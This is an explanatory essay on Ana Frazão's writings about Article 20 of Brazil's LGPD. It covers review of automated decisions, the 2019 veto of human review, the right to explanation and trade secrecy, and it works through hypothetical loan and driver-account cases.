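# Ana Frazão on automated decisions, algorithmic transparency and explanation under Brazil's data protection law

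## Article 20 and Frazão's writings on it

Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law (the LGPD, Law 13.709 of 14 August 2018) covers decisions that computers make about people without human involvement, such as when a bank's software refuses a loan or a recruitment system discards an application. People may ask for a review of any such decision that affects their interests, and for information on how the system reached it. The original text also required a human to carry out the review. A presidential measure removed that requirement in December 2018, before the law had taken effect, and an attempt to restore it failed in the Senate by one vote in October 2019.

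Ana Frazão, one of the Brazilian scholars who have written most persistently on the subject, is a lawyer who teaches civil, commercial and economic law at the University of Brasília and once sat on the council of Brazil's competition authority. In a June 2023 interview, Revista CNJ's *Proteção de dados e inteligência artificial* (2023), she said that economic power and how markets form had always interested her, and that she disliked the "little boxes" into which lawyers sort themselves. Commercial and competition lawyers each took her for a member of the other group. She named Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation*, a history of how market economies arose and what they did to the societies around them, as a formative book. Her interest in markets is relevant to data protection because the LGPD lists free competition and consumer protection among its foundations, alongside privacy, and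 the automated decisions that worry her are mostly market decisions about who gets credit and at what interest rate, whom a company recruits, and what price each buyer sees.

### What the article provides

The Presidência da República's official compilation, *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018), shows the successive versions of Article 20. The 2019 wording, still in force in August 2025, gives data subjects the right to request review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing of personal data. These expressly include decisions meant to define their personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality.

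Article 5 defines several of these terms. Personal data are information about an identified or identifiable natural person, who is the data subject. The controller is the person or organisation, public or private, that makes the decisions about the processing, and an operator processes data on the controller's behalf. Processing covers practically anything done with data, including collecting, classifying, evaluating and deleting them. A government department can therefore be a controller, as a bank can, but a company cannot invoke Article 20 on its own behalf. Frazão's list of worrying decisions is a little wider than the article on this point, since it includes algorithmic decisions about which companies get access to certain products and services.

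*Contribuições e limites da lei geral de proteção de dados* (2023), an article on the LGPD as a source of rules for artificial intelligence, explains that a data law reaches automated decisions because many automated systems need personal data as inputs or produce data that someone can link to a person. Article 20 would not cover a system that did neither, however much harm it caused.

The word "solely" (*unicamente*) limits Article 20 more than any other, yet none of the nineteen definitions in Article 5 explains it or covers "automated decision". Article 20 clearly applies when software refuses a loan and nobody at the bank looks at the file. It is less clear whether it applies when a clerk sees the score on a screen and clicks to confirm it. Read literally, "solely" excludes that decision because the clerk clicked, but the article still applies if the test is whether the clerk exercised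 any judgment. Under the literal reading, a controller can avoid the article simply by having an employee confirm each decision.

The other condition, that the decision affect the data subject's "interests", is much looser, since the effect need not be serious or touch a legal right. The clause on profiles widens the scope further by treating the creation of a profile as a decision in its own right. As the text reads, a person who learns that a company has classed them as a poor credit risk does not have to wait for a lender to act on the classification to request a review.

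Some automated decisions fall outside Article 20 because the LGPD as a whole does not apply to them. Article 4 excludes processing done exclusively for public security, national defence, state security or the investigation and prosecution of crimes. Separate legislation is to govern those fields, and it must still respect due process and the data subject's rights. Article 20 therefore does not directly cover a police force's risk-scoring software. The LGPD does apply to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Brazil, wherever they keep their servers.

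Article 20 gives the data subject a right to *request* review. Its main clause sets no deadline and no test for the reviewer to apply, and since 2018 it has not specified who or what the reviewer must be. By contrast, Article 19, on access to one's own data, gives the controller fifteen days to produce a full statement. If the controller does nothing, the data subject can petition the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, or turn to a consumer protection body. Individual and collective court actions are also possible.

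Paragraph 1 requires the controller to provide, on request, clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the automated decision, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy, the LGPD's term for trade secrets. The paragraph does not contain the word "explanation", but lawyers commonly speak of a right to explanation, which Silva and Cruz locate here, with the right to review in the main clause. The two rights depend on each other in practice, since a person who doesn't know why a bank refused a loan will struggle to tell it what to reconsider. Paragraph 1 addresses the problem of opacity, where nobody outside the company can know the grounds of the decision, either because the company keeps them secret or because no one, including the company, can understand them.

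Under paragraph 2, if a controller withholds the information on grounds of secrecy, the ANPD may audit the automated processing for discriminatory aspects. The audit is discretionary and available only after a refusal. Its stated purpose is to check for discrimination, so the ANPD has no express mandate under this paragraph to look for ordinary mistakes, such as an outdated debt or a wrong address. The paragraph also does not entitle the person who requested the information to receive the audit's findings. In the interview, Frazão singles out statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average record of a group to which that person belongs.

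Article 20 leaves many terms open, and Frazão would rather the regulator define them than the judges. Speaking of the LGPD in general, she told Revista CNJ that the state should settle difficult technical questions by regulation where it can, and give the courts guidelines for the disputes that remain. Otherwise, judges may see the same situation differently, and conflicting rulings will accumulate before the higher courts can settle on a common interpretation. Her example was information security (which technologies count as adequate, and for what level of protection), but "solely" and "clear and adequate information" in Article 20 seem to raise the same difficulty.

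The main model for the LGPD was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to Barbosa (2022), Article 22 of the GDPR was meant to put the rights and freedoms of data subjects first. It gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, with some exceptions. Article 20 of the LGPD instead allows the automated decision and offers a remedy afterwards, but it covers a wider class of decisions because any effect on a person's interests is enough.

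### How the human reviewer disappeared

The law of 14 August 2018 allowed data subjects to request review "by a natural person" (*por pessoa natural*), the legal term for a human being rather than a company or other body. Deputy Orlando Silva later reminded his colleagues that the law had spent four years in Congress and that both houses had passed it unanimously.

At the end of December 2018, in the last days of Michel Temer's presidency, the government issued Provisional Measure 869. A provisional measure has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress converts it into an ordinary statute. Measure 869 created the ANPD and removed the words "by a natural person" from the main clause of Article 20. It left paragraphs 1 and 2 of the article unchanged.

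Congress had to consider the measure in 2019, and it tried to restore the human reviewer. It left the main clause as Temer's government had rewritten it and added a paragraph 3 requiring a natural person to carry out the review. The ANPD was to set the terms in regulations that took account of the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of its processing. This was less strict than the 2018 text, which made no distinction between a national bank and a company of three people.

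President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed paragraph 3. The Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019) records that the ministries of the economy and of science, the Comptroller General's office and the Central Bank had asked for the veto. The message cites the burden on companies, especially startups, and the effect on the supply of credit. The rest of the bill became Law 13.853 and was published in the official gazette on 9 July. The compiled text of the LGPD now has only the word "vetoed" in brackets under paragraph 3.

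In Brazil, Congress reviews presidential vetoes and can override them. Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso* reported that a civil society coalition asked members to reverse at least three of the nine vetoes on the data protection bill, including the one on human review. According to *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), by Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, Congress decided eight of the nine on 24 September, rejecting five and keeping three, which left only the veto on paragraph 3.

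It came up at a joint session on 2 October 2019. Members voted on a batch of other vetoes by a general ballot, but the Congresso Nacional's *Resultado geral da apuração da cédula* (2019), the official tally of that ballot, lists paragraph 3 as set aside for a separate vote. To override a veto takes an absolute majority of each house, which means 257 deputies and 41 senators, however many turn up. The transcript of the session, the Congresso Nacional's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2019), gives the result:

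| House | To keep the veto | To reject it | Needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Deputies | 163 | 261 | 257 |
| Senate | 15 | 40 | 41 |

The deputies overrode the veto with four votes to spare. The senators fell one short, and so the veto stood.

The transcript shows that the late hour had a lot to do with this. The Senate voted in the evening, after the first-round vote on a pension reform, when many senators had gone back to their offices. Davi Alcolumbre, who was presiding, counted seventy as present, read out the names of the missing and had staff telephone the party leaders. Meanwhile, opinion was moving against the veto. The leader of the MDB, a large centrist party, first recommended keeping it, then changed the recommendation after talking to other leaders. The Democrats, who had also supported it at first, released their senators to vote as they liked. Rodrigo Cunha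 of the PSDB asked Alcolumbre to wait for more senators to arrive, and Alcolumbre allowed ten more minutes. When he closed the vote, only fifty-five senators had voted for or against.

Nearly three quarters of the senators who took a side, and more than three fifths of the deputies, wanted to restore human review, so the outcome was not a considered rejection of it by Congress. Even so, the law does not require a human reviewer. Serpro told its readers that a second machine could now review the first one's decision. The wording allows this, but it also allows a controller to give the job to a person. The human review promised in 2018 never applied to any decision, because the LGPD took effect only in September 2020.

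### Frazão's works on the law

Frazão published on the LGPD both before and after this change. She began in 2018, when Article 20 still provided for a human reviewer, with a series of columns on the new law for JOTA, a Brazilian legal news site. In 2019 she published a collection on the LGPD, which she edited with the civil law specialists Gustavo Tepedino and Milena Donato Oliva. She also edited a collection with Caitlin Mulholland on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence and responsibility for it.

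Frazão's work that most directly concerns Article 20 is a 2020 chapter written with Carlos Goettenauer for a book on civil law in the age of artificial intelligence. Its title translates as "The legal imitation game", and its subtitle presents the right to review of algorithmic decisions as a means of reconciling natural language with mathematical infrastructure. In a question to Frazão, Revista CNJ's interviewers said the chapter treats law and technology as two ways of regulating conduct, with law working in natural language and algorithms in a language of their own. According to the interviewers, Frazão and Goettenauer want to rethink review so that it recovers the "linguistic dimension" of algorithmic decisions. When the chapter came out, the veto had stood for some months, and the law no longer required a human to carry out the review.

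*Compliance e políticas de proteção de dados* (2022), which Frazão edited with Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, approaches the LGPD from the company's side. Compliance here means the internal rules and checks an organisation uses to stay within the law. According to Revista CNJ's interviewers, Frazão's work in the book draws on behavioural economics, neo-institutional economics and economic sociology to criticise regulation that relies on penalties alone. In her reply, she added that compliance programmes "do not exist in a vacuum" and that the state keeps its power to punish.

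## Why Frazão thinks review needs a human being

When Revista CNJ asked Frazão in 2023 how artificial intelligence affects the regulation of automated decisions, she said that it worried her considerably. She was concerned about complex decisions that depend on values and subjective assessments and directly affect someone's life, which she thinks people should never delegate entirely to machines. She had already written in 2018 that the way decisions were being transferred to machines made them "true oracles of our time", a sentence that Heloísa Rodrigues da Rocha uses as an epigraph.

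In her answer, Frazão was arguing about what such decisions need. She did not mention Article 20 or the 2019 veto, and it would take further argument to show what Brazilian law requires.

### The argument

Frazão's argument starts from a claim in her 2020 chapter with Goettenauer that law works in natural language and algorithms do not. A disputed bank decision illustrates why this matters for review. If the bank tells a customer that she missed a payment in March, she can reply that she paid, or that the bank's app was down that day. But if its formula subtracts forty points, she has nothing to reply to until somebody explains the deduction in words, which a second calculation would not do.

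In the interview, Frazão also said that machine learning finds patterns and statistics, and that some of the more sophisticated systems calculate probabilities. She considers all of this useful, but thinks that associations never cover the whole of a human or social situation, and that probabilities fail where there is great uncertainty. A lender can count how often people with a certain record have defaulted, but it has no data on kinds of cases that have not happened yet.

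She then named some kinds of reasoning that algorithms lack. They work with correlations, not causes, so a program may link moving house often with defaulting often without establishing whether moving contributes to default. They do not handle counterfactuals, questions about what would have happened had something been different. They also do not reframe a problem, as people do when they realise they have been asking the wrong question. Frazão said that algorithms "still" do not make such judgments and that, according to some, they never will, so part of her claim was about the technology of 2023.

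Her remaining premise is that machines bear no moral responsibility for their results. She considers such responsibility fundamental when a question is ethical, subjective and highly complex. She also said that someone can break into an algorithmic system and manipulate its decisions, a risk that human decisions do not carry. That seems overstated, since people take bribes and fall for forged documents, though an intruder in a bank's software could alter far more decisions at once.

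Frazão wants people to complement automated scoring rather than merely supervise it, by working out what the machine's judgments leave out and supplying that themselves. She doesn't conclude that lenders or employers should give up such scoring. Silva (2024), in *As dimensões do direito à explicação em decisões automatizadas tomadas por máquinas*, an undergraduate thesis that Frazão supervised, cites a 2023 chapter of hers for the similar point that whoever chooses a machine to judge people also chooses a standardised process, driven by volumes of data, with no complex analysis of subjective factors.

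### A loan refused at 580

In a hypothetical case, a woman asks a bank for a loan of 10,000 reais. The bank's software adds up points and approves anyone who reaches 600.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 450 |
| Monthly income | +90 |
| Eight months in her current job | +20 |
| No other loans | +60 |
| One missed payment last year | −40 |
| Total | 580 |

The software refuses the loan and she requests a review. If the bank runs the same program on the same data, it will get 580 every time. A different program might return 575 or 605, but it would still be using only these few facts about her. Since Article 20 sets no standard for a review, the bank could argue that either run satisfies the article.

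A person might discover that the missed payment was a phone bill that the company had issued by mistake and later cancelled. Without that entry, her score is 620 and she gets the loan. This case does little to support Frazão's argument, because the software would reach the same result once somebody had corrected the entry. The LGPD also gives people a separate right to have their data corrected. Marco Almada and Juliano Maranhão explain in *Contribuições e limites da lei geral de proteção de dados* that review adds to this right because refusing someone is an action, which can be wrong even when all the information behind it is true.

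Suppose she really did miss the payment, because she spent a month in hospital, and has paid on time ever since. Every line of the table is accurate, and the software has added the lines up correctly. A reviewer has to ask why she missed the payment, whether she would have missed it had she been well, and whether it is likely to happen again. The reviewer could also consider whether she can repay the 10,000 reais in two years instead of one. The reviewer may still refuse the loan, but she would then have a reason she could dispute.

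None of this helps if the reviewer cannot change the result. Wimmer and Doneda (2021), in *“Falhas de IA” e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas*, report that the Article 29 Working Party, a European body that issued guidance on the GDPR, held that a controller cannot avoid the rule on solely automated decisions through token human intervention. Under its guidance, the person must have the authority and competence to alter the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidance doesn't bind anyone in Brazil, but the same reasoning applies there. If a clerk can read the 580 on the screen but has no power to depart from the cut-off, the review is no different from running the program again.

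### The government's case against human review

The government gave reasons for its 2019 veto beyond the burden on startups. In the passage Wimmer and Doneda quote, it argued that requiring human review of every solely automated decision would make many companies' current business models unviable. It said the requirement would also interfere with credit risk analysis and with new business models at financial institutions. Consumer credit would suffer in volume, price and the quality of guarantees, which would in turn affect inflation and monetary policy.

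There is some truth to this. Automated lending is cheap because nobody reads the files, and the profit on a small loan may not cover half an hour of an employee's time. Refused applicants also have little to lose by asking for a review. If a lender refuses 20,000 people a month, one in twenty of them requests a review, and each review takes twenty minutes, the reviews would take about 333 hours a month, or the work of two full-time employees. A national bank could easily spare two people, but they would be a fifth of the staff at a startup with ten employees. If the reviewers then approved borrowers who default more often, the lender would have to raise its interest rates for everyone.

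The breadth of Article 20 makes the worry more serious. Wimmer and Doneda ask whether any interest, however trivial, would entitle someone to a review, and note that Frazão raised similar questions in 2018.

Still, the government's reasons didn't fit the vetoed paragraph well. They made a reasonable case for a narrower rule but a much weaker one for having no rule. The paragraph let the ANPD adjust the duty to a company's size, so the ten-person startup could have had lighter rules. The number of reviews would also have depended on how many people asked for one, not on how many decisions the software made. The government gave no figures for the effects on credit or inflation. Review itself also wasn't new to lenders. As Silva notes, Brazil's 2011 law on credit history databases, the *Lei do Cadastro Positivo*, gives registered borrowers a right to request review of decisions made exclusively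 by automated means, although it doesn't require a human reviewer either.

Wimmer and Doneda make the opposite criticism of the vetoed paragraph. They argue that its criteria were essentially economic and no longer reflected the idea that review protects a person's autonomy. A single decision by a small company can ruin someone, and so matter more than thousands of minor decisions by a large one.

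Frazão's premises count against the assumption that the cheaper procedure gives applicants the same thing for less money, though they don't refute the argument about cost itself. If she is right, running the program a second time gives the woman who was in hospital no review at all.

### Rival readings of Article 20

Almada and Maranhão read the article as permitting automated decisions, because a right to request review of them presupposes that controllers may make them if they meet the law's other requirements. They consider this stronger than the absence of a prohibition, because it gives the controller a right. They also conclude that the legislature ultimately rejected human review. That is a fair description of the outcome, but it doesn't reliably show what the legislators intended, since the veto survived by a single vote in the Senate.

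They are closer to Frazão on what review is for. They give it three purposes: to improve the quality of data and results, to protect the values that automation affects, and to let people contest a decision without going to court. They also cite an argument that people should be able to contest a machine's decision even when the machine performs better than a human would. A second program could serve the first purpose quite well by catching errors. But if contesting a decision means putting one's case to somebody and getting an answer, a program that can't follow the applicant's argument probably couldn't serve the third. So they disagree with Frazão mostly about what the law requires.

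Korkmaz (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Revisão de decisões automatizadas na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, interprets Article 20 in the light of the Constitution and argues that human intervention is important if review is to have any substance. Like Frazão and Goettenauer, Korkmaz turns to language, specifically the philosophy of language, to find the limits of automated judgment. The obvious difficulty with this reading is that the words "by a natural person" were deleted from the law. A defender can answer that the deletion left the article with no rule on who conducts the review, and that a judge may use constitutional principles to supply one. This argument is reasonable, but it would be hard to accuse a bank that sets up an automated review of ignoring the current text.

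Wimmer and Doneda take a middle position. They think human involvement can be an ethical requirement regardless of error rates when right and wrong are subjective, or when a decision depends on perceptions and values that are inaccessible to machines. But they think it can be lighter where the system is transparent and open to audit, or where little is at stake for the person. This fits Frazão's argument better than a uniform rule would, since she too was speaking of complex decisions.

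### The faults of human reviewers

Frazão's position is close to the "better together" argument, which Silva prefers, that people decide better with a machine's information than without it. Many people would rather leave the decision to the machine. Silva describes one argument for doing so, which Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi call the "awful human argument" in the Fordham Law Review. According to this argument, people are so prejudiced, slow and irrational that machines decide better. Wimmer and Doneda report a related view, that software can learn to disregard discriminatory factors more effectively than people can.

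Frazão concedes that automation can reduce noise, the unwanted variation between decisions on the same facts. If the bank gave the hospital file to two reviewers, one might approve the loan and the other refuse it. But she argues that automation makes bias worse, because software picks up existing discrimination as a pattern and repeats it. This is a good reason to distrust the software, but it doesn't show that a human reviewer is any less biased.

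Reviewers may also defer to the machine. The bank's reviewer sees the 580 and the refusal before reading anything else. Confirming the refusal takes a few seconds and nobody will ask about it, while overruling it means writing a justification and perhaps taking the blame if the woman defaults. Opacity makes this worse because, as Wimmer and Doneda point out, it can prevent a reviewer from identifying the system's errors. A company could easily end up with a human reviewer who never exercises any judgment.

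This weakens the 2018 text of Article 20 more than it weakens Frazão's argument. She asks for people who supply what the machine lacks, and a reviewer who confirms every decision doesn't supply it. The words "by a natural person" would not have guaranteed a better reviewer. The law would also have had to give reviewers the power to change results, and enough time and information to use that power.

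### Machine reasoning and moral responsibility

Frazão's premise about reasoning no longer holds as a general claim about algorithms. The leading AI systems of 2026 can read a letter from a hospital, work out why someone probably missed a payment, consider what would have happened otherwise and suggest a longer loan. They do this in natural language, so the contrast between the language of law and the language of algorithms is also less sharp than it was in 2020. Wimmer and Doneda argue that a computer can perform tasks that people associate with understanding without understanding anything. They may be right, but the woman who wants the loan mainly needs a review that takes account of what a careful person would notice.

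The premise is still true of the simpler scoring models that many lenders use. The program in the example adds up points. It can calculate that she would have scored 620 without the missed payment, but that counterfactual is about the formula, not about whether she would repay. The premise therefore still shows that something more capable than the scoring model should look at her case, but no longer that it has to be a person.

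The premise about moral responsibility holds however capable the machine is, because nobody can sensibly blame a program for being careless or unfair. Wimmer and Doneda cite a similar statement in a 2021 UNESCO recommendation, that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. The recommendation calls for a final human decision only in matters of life and death or when effects are irreversible or hard to reverse.

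The premise that some person must answer for the refusal may not show that a person must look at each disputed case. The bank could be legally responsible whoever carries out the review, and the manager who chose the cut-off of 600 could be morally responsible for it. Frazão needs a further step, and her emphasis on complex value judgments suggests one. The manager never considered a borrower who had been in hospital. If no one weighs that fact during the review either, nobody has made the judgment for which someone is supposed to be responsible.

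Human review seems right for hard cases, such as the hospital stay or a job application from someone with an unusual career, but excessive for a cancelled phone bill, which a program could check and correct in seconds. Article 20 covers both, so requiring a human reviewer for every decision under it would go further than Frazão's argument does.

### Proposals for a new law

Congress may yet deal with some of this in a general law on AI. Silva, writing in 2024, lists Bill 2338/2023 among the proposals then before it and finds that they add new issues to the debate on explanation. A Senado Federal report on amendments to the planned law describes number 145, by Senator Mecias de Jesus, which would place a duty of diligence on those who develop, distribute or apply AI systems to prevent abuses of workers' rights, and would require them to ensure human review of algorithmic decisions that affect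 those rights. This is much narrower than the 2018 text of the LGPD, since it would not help the woman who wants a loan. It may be wider in one respect, because the amendment, as the report summarises it, covers "algorithmic decisions" without the word "solely", so it could apply even where a manager had clicked to confirm the software's proposal.

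## Explanation, opacity and trade secrets

Frazão described both sources of opacity, secrecy and unintelligibility, in her interview with Revista CNJ. Companies generally don't want to disclose their code, which they treat as a trade secret. She also agreed with authors who consider automated decisions unintelligible, meaning that nobody can work out how a system got from its inputs to its output. She said that even a data scientist would have no way to assess the results.

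### Secret systems and unintelligible systems

In the American case of Eric Loomis, which Silva discusses, a program called COMPAS rated Loomis as high-risk, and a Wisconsin court sentenced him to six years in prison. COMPAS calculates its ratings from answers to a questionnaire, but its maker refused to reveal how, citing trade secrecy. Presumably somebody at the company knew, in which case it could have told Loomis or let an independent expert check the formula in confidence.

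Neither remedy helps much when nobody understands the system. In machine learning, programmers write the learning procedure, and the system derives its decision rule from data. Franzolin, Monteiro and De Laurentis (2025) point out in *A (in) existência de um direito à explicação de decisões automatizadas* that experts who read the source code can therefore miss problems, since the code contains the learning method and not the rule. The rule is in the trained model, which may consist of millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to anything a person would call a reason.

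Frazão reported that many authors therefore favor controlling results, which means judging a system by its decisions rather than by how it reaches them. Suppose a ride-hailing company's software removes 2,000 drivers a month for suspected fraud. Investigators could re-examine the evidence in 200 of these cases, chosen at random. If 30 of the 200 drivers had done nothing wrong, the company would know that it was probably removing about 300 honest drivers a month, and could adjust the software or stop using it, all without anyone examining how the model works. But an honest driver who lost his account would know only that such mistakes happen, and would not learn whether his own removal was a mistake.

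Frazão's remark about data scientists is too strong for some systems, since anyone can follow a program that adds up points, like the one that refused the loan at 580. Silva accepts that explaining an individual decision may often be infeasible or too expensive, but concludes that explanation is possible, within limits, even for neural networks. In the LGPD textbook *Curso de proteção de dados pessoais*, Frazão, Carvalho and Milanez (2022) discuss trade secrets and explainability under separate headings in their treatment of Article 20, and phrase the second heading as a question about whether explainability is unattainable.

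A company can also keep a model secret without understanding it. An auditor who gained access to such a model would still have to test its decisions.

### Three kinds of explanation

People mean different things by "explanation". Suppose a driver gets a fraud score of 93 from the ride-hailing company's software, which scores every driver from 0 to 100 and removes anyone who reaches 90.

| Kind of explanation | What the company might tell the driver |
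|---|---|
| The general logic of the system | The software compares routes, cancellations and passenger complaints with those in past fraud cases. |
| The reasons for this decision | On 14 of your trips last month, your phone's location did not match the route you charged for. |
| The change that would have altered the outcome | With nine such trips instead of 14, your score would have been 88 and you would have kept your account. |

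A driver who knows only the general logic can object to the kinds of data the company uses, but he can't respond about his own case. If he knows the reasons, he can reply that his phone was faulty and produce the repair bill. If he knows what would have changed the outcome, he can see how close he was to the limit, but not whether the 14 mismatches were evidence of fraud. A dishonest driver could also use that information to stay just under 90.

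The company can produce this last kind of explanation, usually called counterfactual, by changing an input and running the program again, even if nobody knows how the model works. But several different changes might each have saved the driver's account, and the company could mention only the one that suited it.

Franzolin and colleagues also distinguish explanations by when the company gives them. Before a decision, a company can explain only how its system works in general. Afterwards, it can also give its reasons for that decision.

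### What paragraph 1 requires

Paragraph 1 of Article 20 covers the criteria and procedures "used for the automated decision". The singular "decision" and the word "used" suggest a particular decision already made, so a general description of the software should not be enough. The driver would be entitled to know that mismatched locations counted against him. It is less clear that he could learn how much they counted, and the paragraph does not mention what would have changed the outcome.

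The paragraph makes an exception for secrets but not for systems that are too complex to explain. Read literally, it puts a controller in breach even if the controller genuinely cannot identify the criteria its own system used. That would be a strong reason to use simpler models for decisions about people. But the legislators may not have thought about the problem, and a court might hesitate to outlaw a whole class of software just because the paragraph lacks an exception for it.

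The lawyer Renato Leite Monteiro (2018), in *Existe um direito à explicação na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, argued soon after the LGPD passed that the law contains a right to explanation. His opening example is a mortgage applicant who was offered an interest rate far above the advertised one, despite having no debts and always paying on time. The bank manager could only tell the applicant that the system calculates the rate. Monteiro derives the right from the LGPD's principle of transparency, which guarantees data subjects clear, precise and accessible information about processing. He defines the right as one to enough intelligible information to understand the logic and criteria applied to one's data.

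Monteiro also shows that borrowers already had a similar right. The 2011 law on credit histories lets registered borrowers know the main elements and criteria of a risk analysis, again subject to business secrecy. The Superior Court of Justice, which has the last word on most questions of federal statute, later held that companies may calculate credit scores without consumers' consent, but that consumers may ask which personal information went into the score and where it came from. In another case, the court allowed consumers to sue for an explanation only if the score had affected them when they tried to get credit.

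Monteiro thinks judges should read the LGPD in light of these rulings. He concludes that the law goes further than the GDPR, because it covers every sector and lacks some of the European exceptions, such as the one for automated decisions necessary for a contract.

The credit rulings are good evidence that Brazilian courts will enforce a duty to explain, but they require rather little. The rule the court adopted covers the information and its sources, but not how much each item counted. Monteiro also relied on human review, expecting the reviewer to clarify which criteria had led to the new decision. The law no longer requires a human reviewer.

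Franzolin and colleagues doubt that the LGPD contains a right to explanation. The statute never mentions one, and paragraph 1 does not specify which criteria or procedures the controller must describe. They compare the LGPD with Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision and its envisaged consequences. They take "envisaged consequences" to refer to the future, and infer that the article covers only how a system works in general. They think much the same is true in Brazil.

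This argument transfers poorly to Brazil, because paragraph 1 refers to criteria and procedures already used and doesn't mention envisaged consequences. The missing name also matters little, since a duty to give people information on request amounts to a right to that information. European law has also become clearer. In February 2025, in a case involving the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

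Franzolin and colleagues argue more convincingly that even the simplest version of a complex algorithm may mean little to a layperson. They describe an alternative, taken from Almada, in which the company reports whether its system followed the rules for the decision, given the person's data. If it did not, the person has grounds to ask for human intervention. Such a report would reveal a malfunction, but it would not help the driver if the software had correctly applied a bad rule.

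The AI bill that the Senate approved in December 2024 would remove some of the doubt. According to Franzolin and colleagues, it would create an express right to an explanation of the criteria for a decision and, where appropriate, their weight in the person's case. The explanation would be due within fifteen days, and that deadline could be extended once.

### What a company may keep secret

According to Silva, Frazão observed in a JOTA column of 9 June 2021, "Algorithmic transparency v. trade secrecy" (translated title), that the LGPD mentions commercial and industrial secrecy more than ten times. Silva adds that the statute doesn't explain how to reconcile transparency with secrecy and leaves the details to the ANPD.

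Brazil's industrial property law of 1996 protects confidential knowledge, information or data that a business can use, unless they are public or obvious to an expert. Lindoso (2025), in *Tensões entre sigilo e transparência*, explains that this protection lasts only as long as the information stays secret. It gives the company no monopoly, so a rival that discovers the same thing through its own research may use it. Companies like trade secrets because they involve little bureaucracy, cover many kinds of information and have no fixed expiry date. Because there is so little bureaucracy, probably no official has checked whether the information qualifies when a company first invokes secrecy against a data subject.

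Lindoso (2024), in *A opacidade e os segredos de negócio no mercado de dados pessoais*, a doctoral thesis that Frazão supervised, argues that a company's choice to classify databases, personal data or algorithms as trade secrets is not neutral. A company could protect an original database by copyright, for example. If it chooses secrecy instead, it also makes it harder for data subjects and the authorities to get an explanation. Lindoso criticises the LGPD for helping companies do this. She is persuasive that companies have an incentive to choose secrecy, but they can also have honest reasons, since secrecy may protect a system from hackers.

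The LGPD has no test for what counts as a trade secret, so Monteiro recommends deciding case by case. The exception limits what a controller must reveal but does not excuse it from answering. Companies could sensibly withhold source code, trained models and probably exact weights, because these would help a rival copy the system. Silva argues that an explanation needs no source code or confidential strategy, only understandable information about the relevant parameters. The company should still name the criteria, identify the personal data it used and describe the procedure. It would also be odd to withhold facts about the data subject from that person as trade secrets.

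Criteria are the hardest case. A lender might discover that people who let their phone batteries run down default more often, and would lose an advantage by telling applicants. But paragraph 1 specifically requires information about criteria. If companies could withhold every criterion their rivals would like to know, little of the duty would remain.

When a company refuses on grounds of secrecy, paragraph 2 lets the ANPD audit the processing for discrimination. Monteiro expects the authority to do this through an administrative process in which the company can defend itself, and warns that it will need highly specialised staff. Showing a trade secret to the auditors need not end its secrecy. Lindoso gives several examples of companies disclosing secrets to public bodies under safeguards. Drug makers submit confidential data to register their products, and the competition authority receives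 trade secrets in proceedings that also involve the company's direct competitors.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about how far inspectors may go. Silva explains that authorities can obtain the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to assess compliance, and only after tests, audits and checks of the documentation have proved insufficient. Paragraph 2 sets no such sequence, but the ANPD could adopt one. This would reassure companies and spare auditors from reading code that may reveal very little about a trained model.

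Paragraph 2 also doesn't cover a company that says its model is too complex to explain, since that company has not invoked secrecy. The ANPD would then have to rely on its general powers of inspection, even though checking a model's results matters most when the model is unintelligible.

The ANPD held a consultation on automated decisions in 2024 and 2025. A rule listing what every answer under paragraph 1 must contain would probably help more people than audits, because the authority can audit only a small number of cases.

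### The inspections of Uber and 99

Trade secrecy has also come up in labour court disputes between drivers and the ride-hailing companies Uber and 99. Silva reports that courts repeatedly refused expert inspections of the companies' algorithms in order to protect trade secrets. The requests covered messages, how the apps distribute rides, what they charge passengers and pass on to drivers, and whether they restrict or favour particular drivers' access to rides. The Superior Labour Court took the view that it could not allow access to this kind of information. On 1 June 2021, JOTA reported that the court had suspended an inspection of 99's algorithm.

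The companies had a legitimate interest to protect, because a rival that knew how Uber matches drivers with passengers and sets fares could copy methods that were expensive to develop.

Frazão's column on transparency and secrecy appeared eight days after the report about 99. In a passage that Silva quotes, she describes an arrangement in which certain experts can attest to the quality, validity and reliability of an algorithmic system while the company keeps its trade secret. Silva connects this with "qualified transparency", an idea from the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale. Pasquale thinks complete transparency would harm privacy and intellectual property. He proposes that a small group of experts investigate algorithms with limited access to information.

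A court-ordered inspection comes close to this arrangement. The judge chooses the expert, and the 1996 law allows parties to disclose trade secrets in sealed proceedings. Secrecy alone is therefore a weak reason to refuse an inspection, though a good reason to limit its scope. For example, if a driver is trying to prove that he is an employee, the judge may need to know whether the app penalises drivers for refusing rides. An expert could check this in the records of rides offered and refused, without seeing the pricing formula.

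### A driver who loses his account

Silva cites a 2024 survey of Brazilian court rulings, the *Painel LGPD nos Tribunais*, which found that they mention Article 20 of the LGPD more often than any other provision on data subjects' rights. Most requests under Article 20 failed. The requests came mainly from drivers in disputes with ride-hailing apps, who wanted recognition as employees or a review of a ban or restriction on their account.

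The driver with the fraud score of 93 would fall under Article 20 if the software removed him without human involvement. Suppose he asks for the reasons and the company replies that he broke its rules on fraud. He cannot answer that accusation without knowing what he is supposed to have done. To comply with paragraph 1, the company should tell him that the software removed him automatically, that mismatched locations counted against him, and which 14 trips it means. It could reasonably withhold its weights and the limit of 90, because fraudsters would find them useful. It might also have to conceal the identity of passengers who complained, to protect their privacy rather than its trade secrets.

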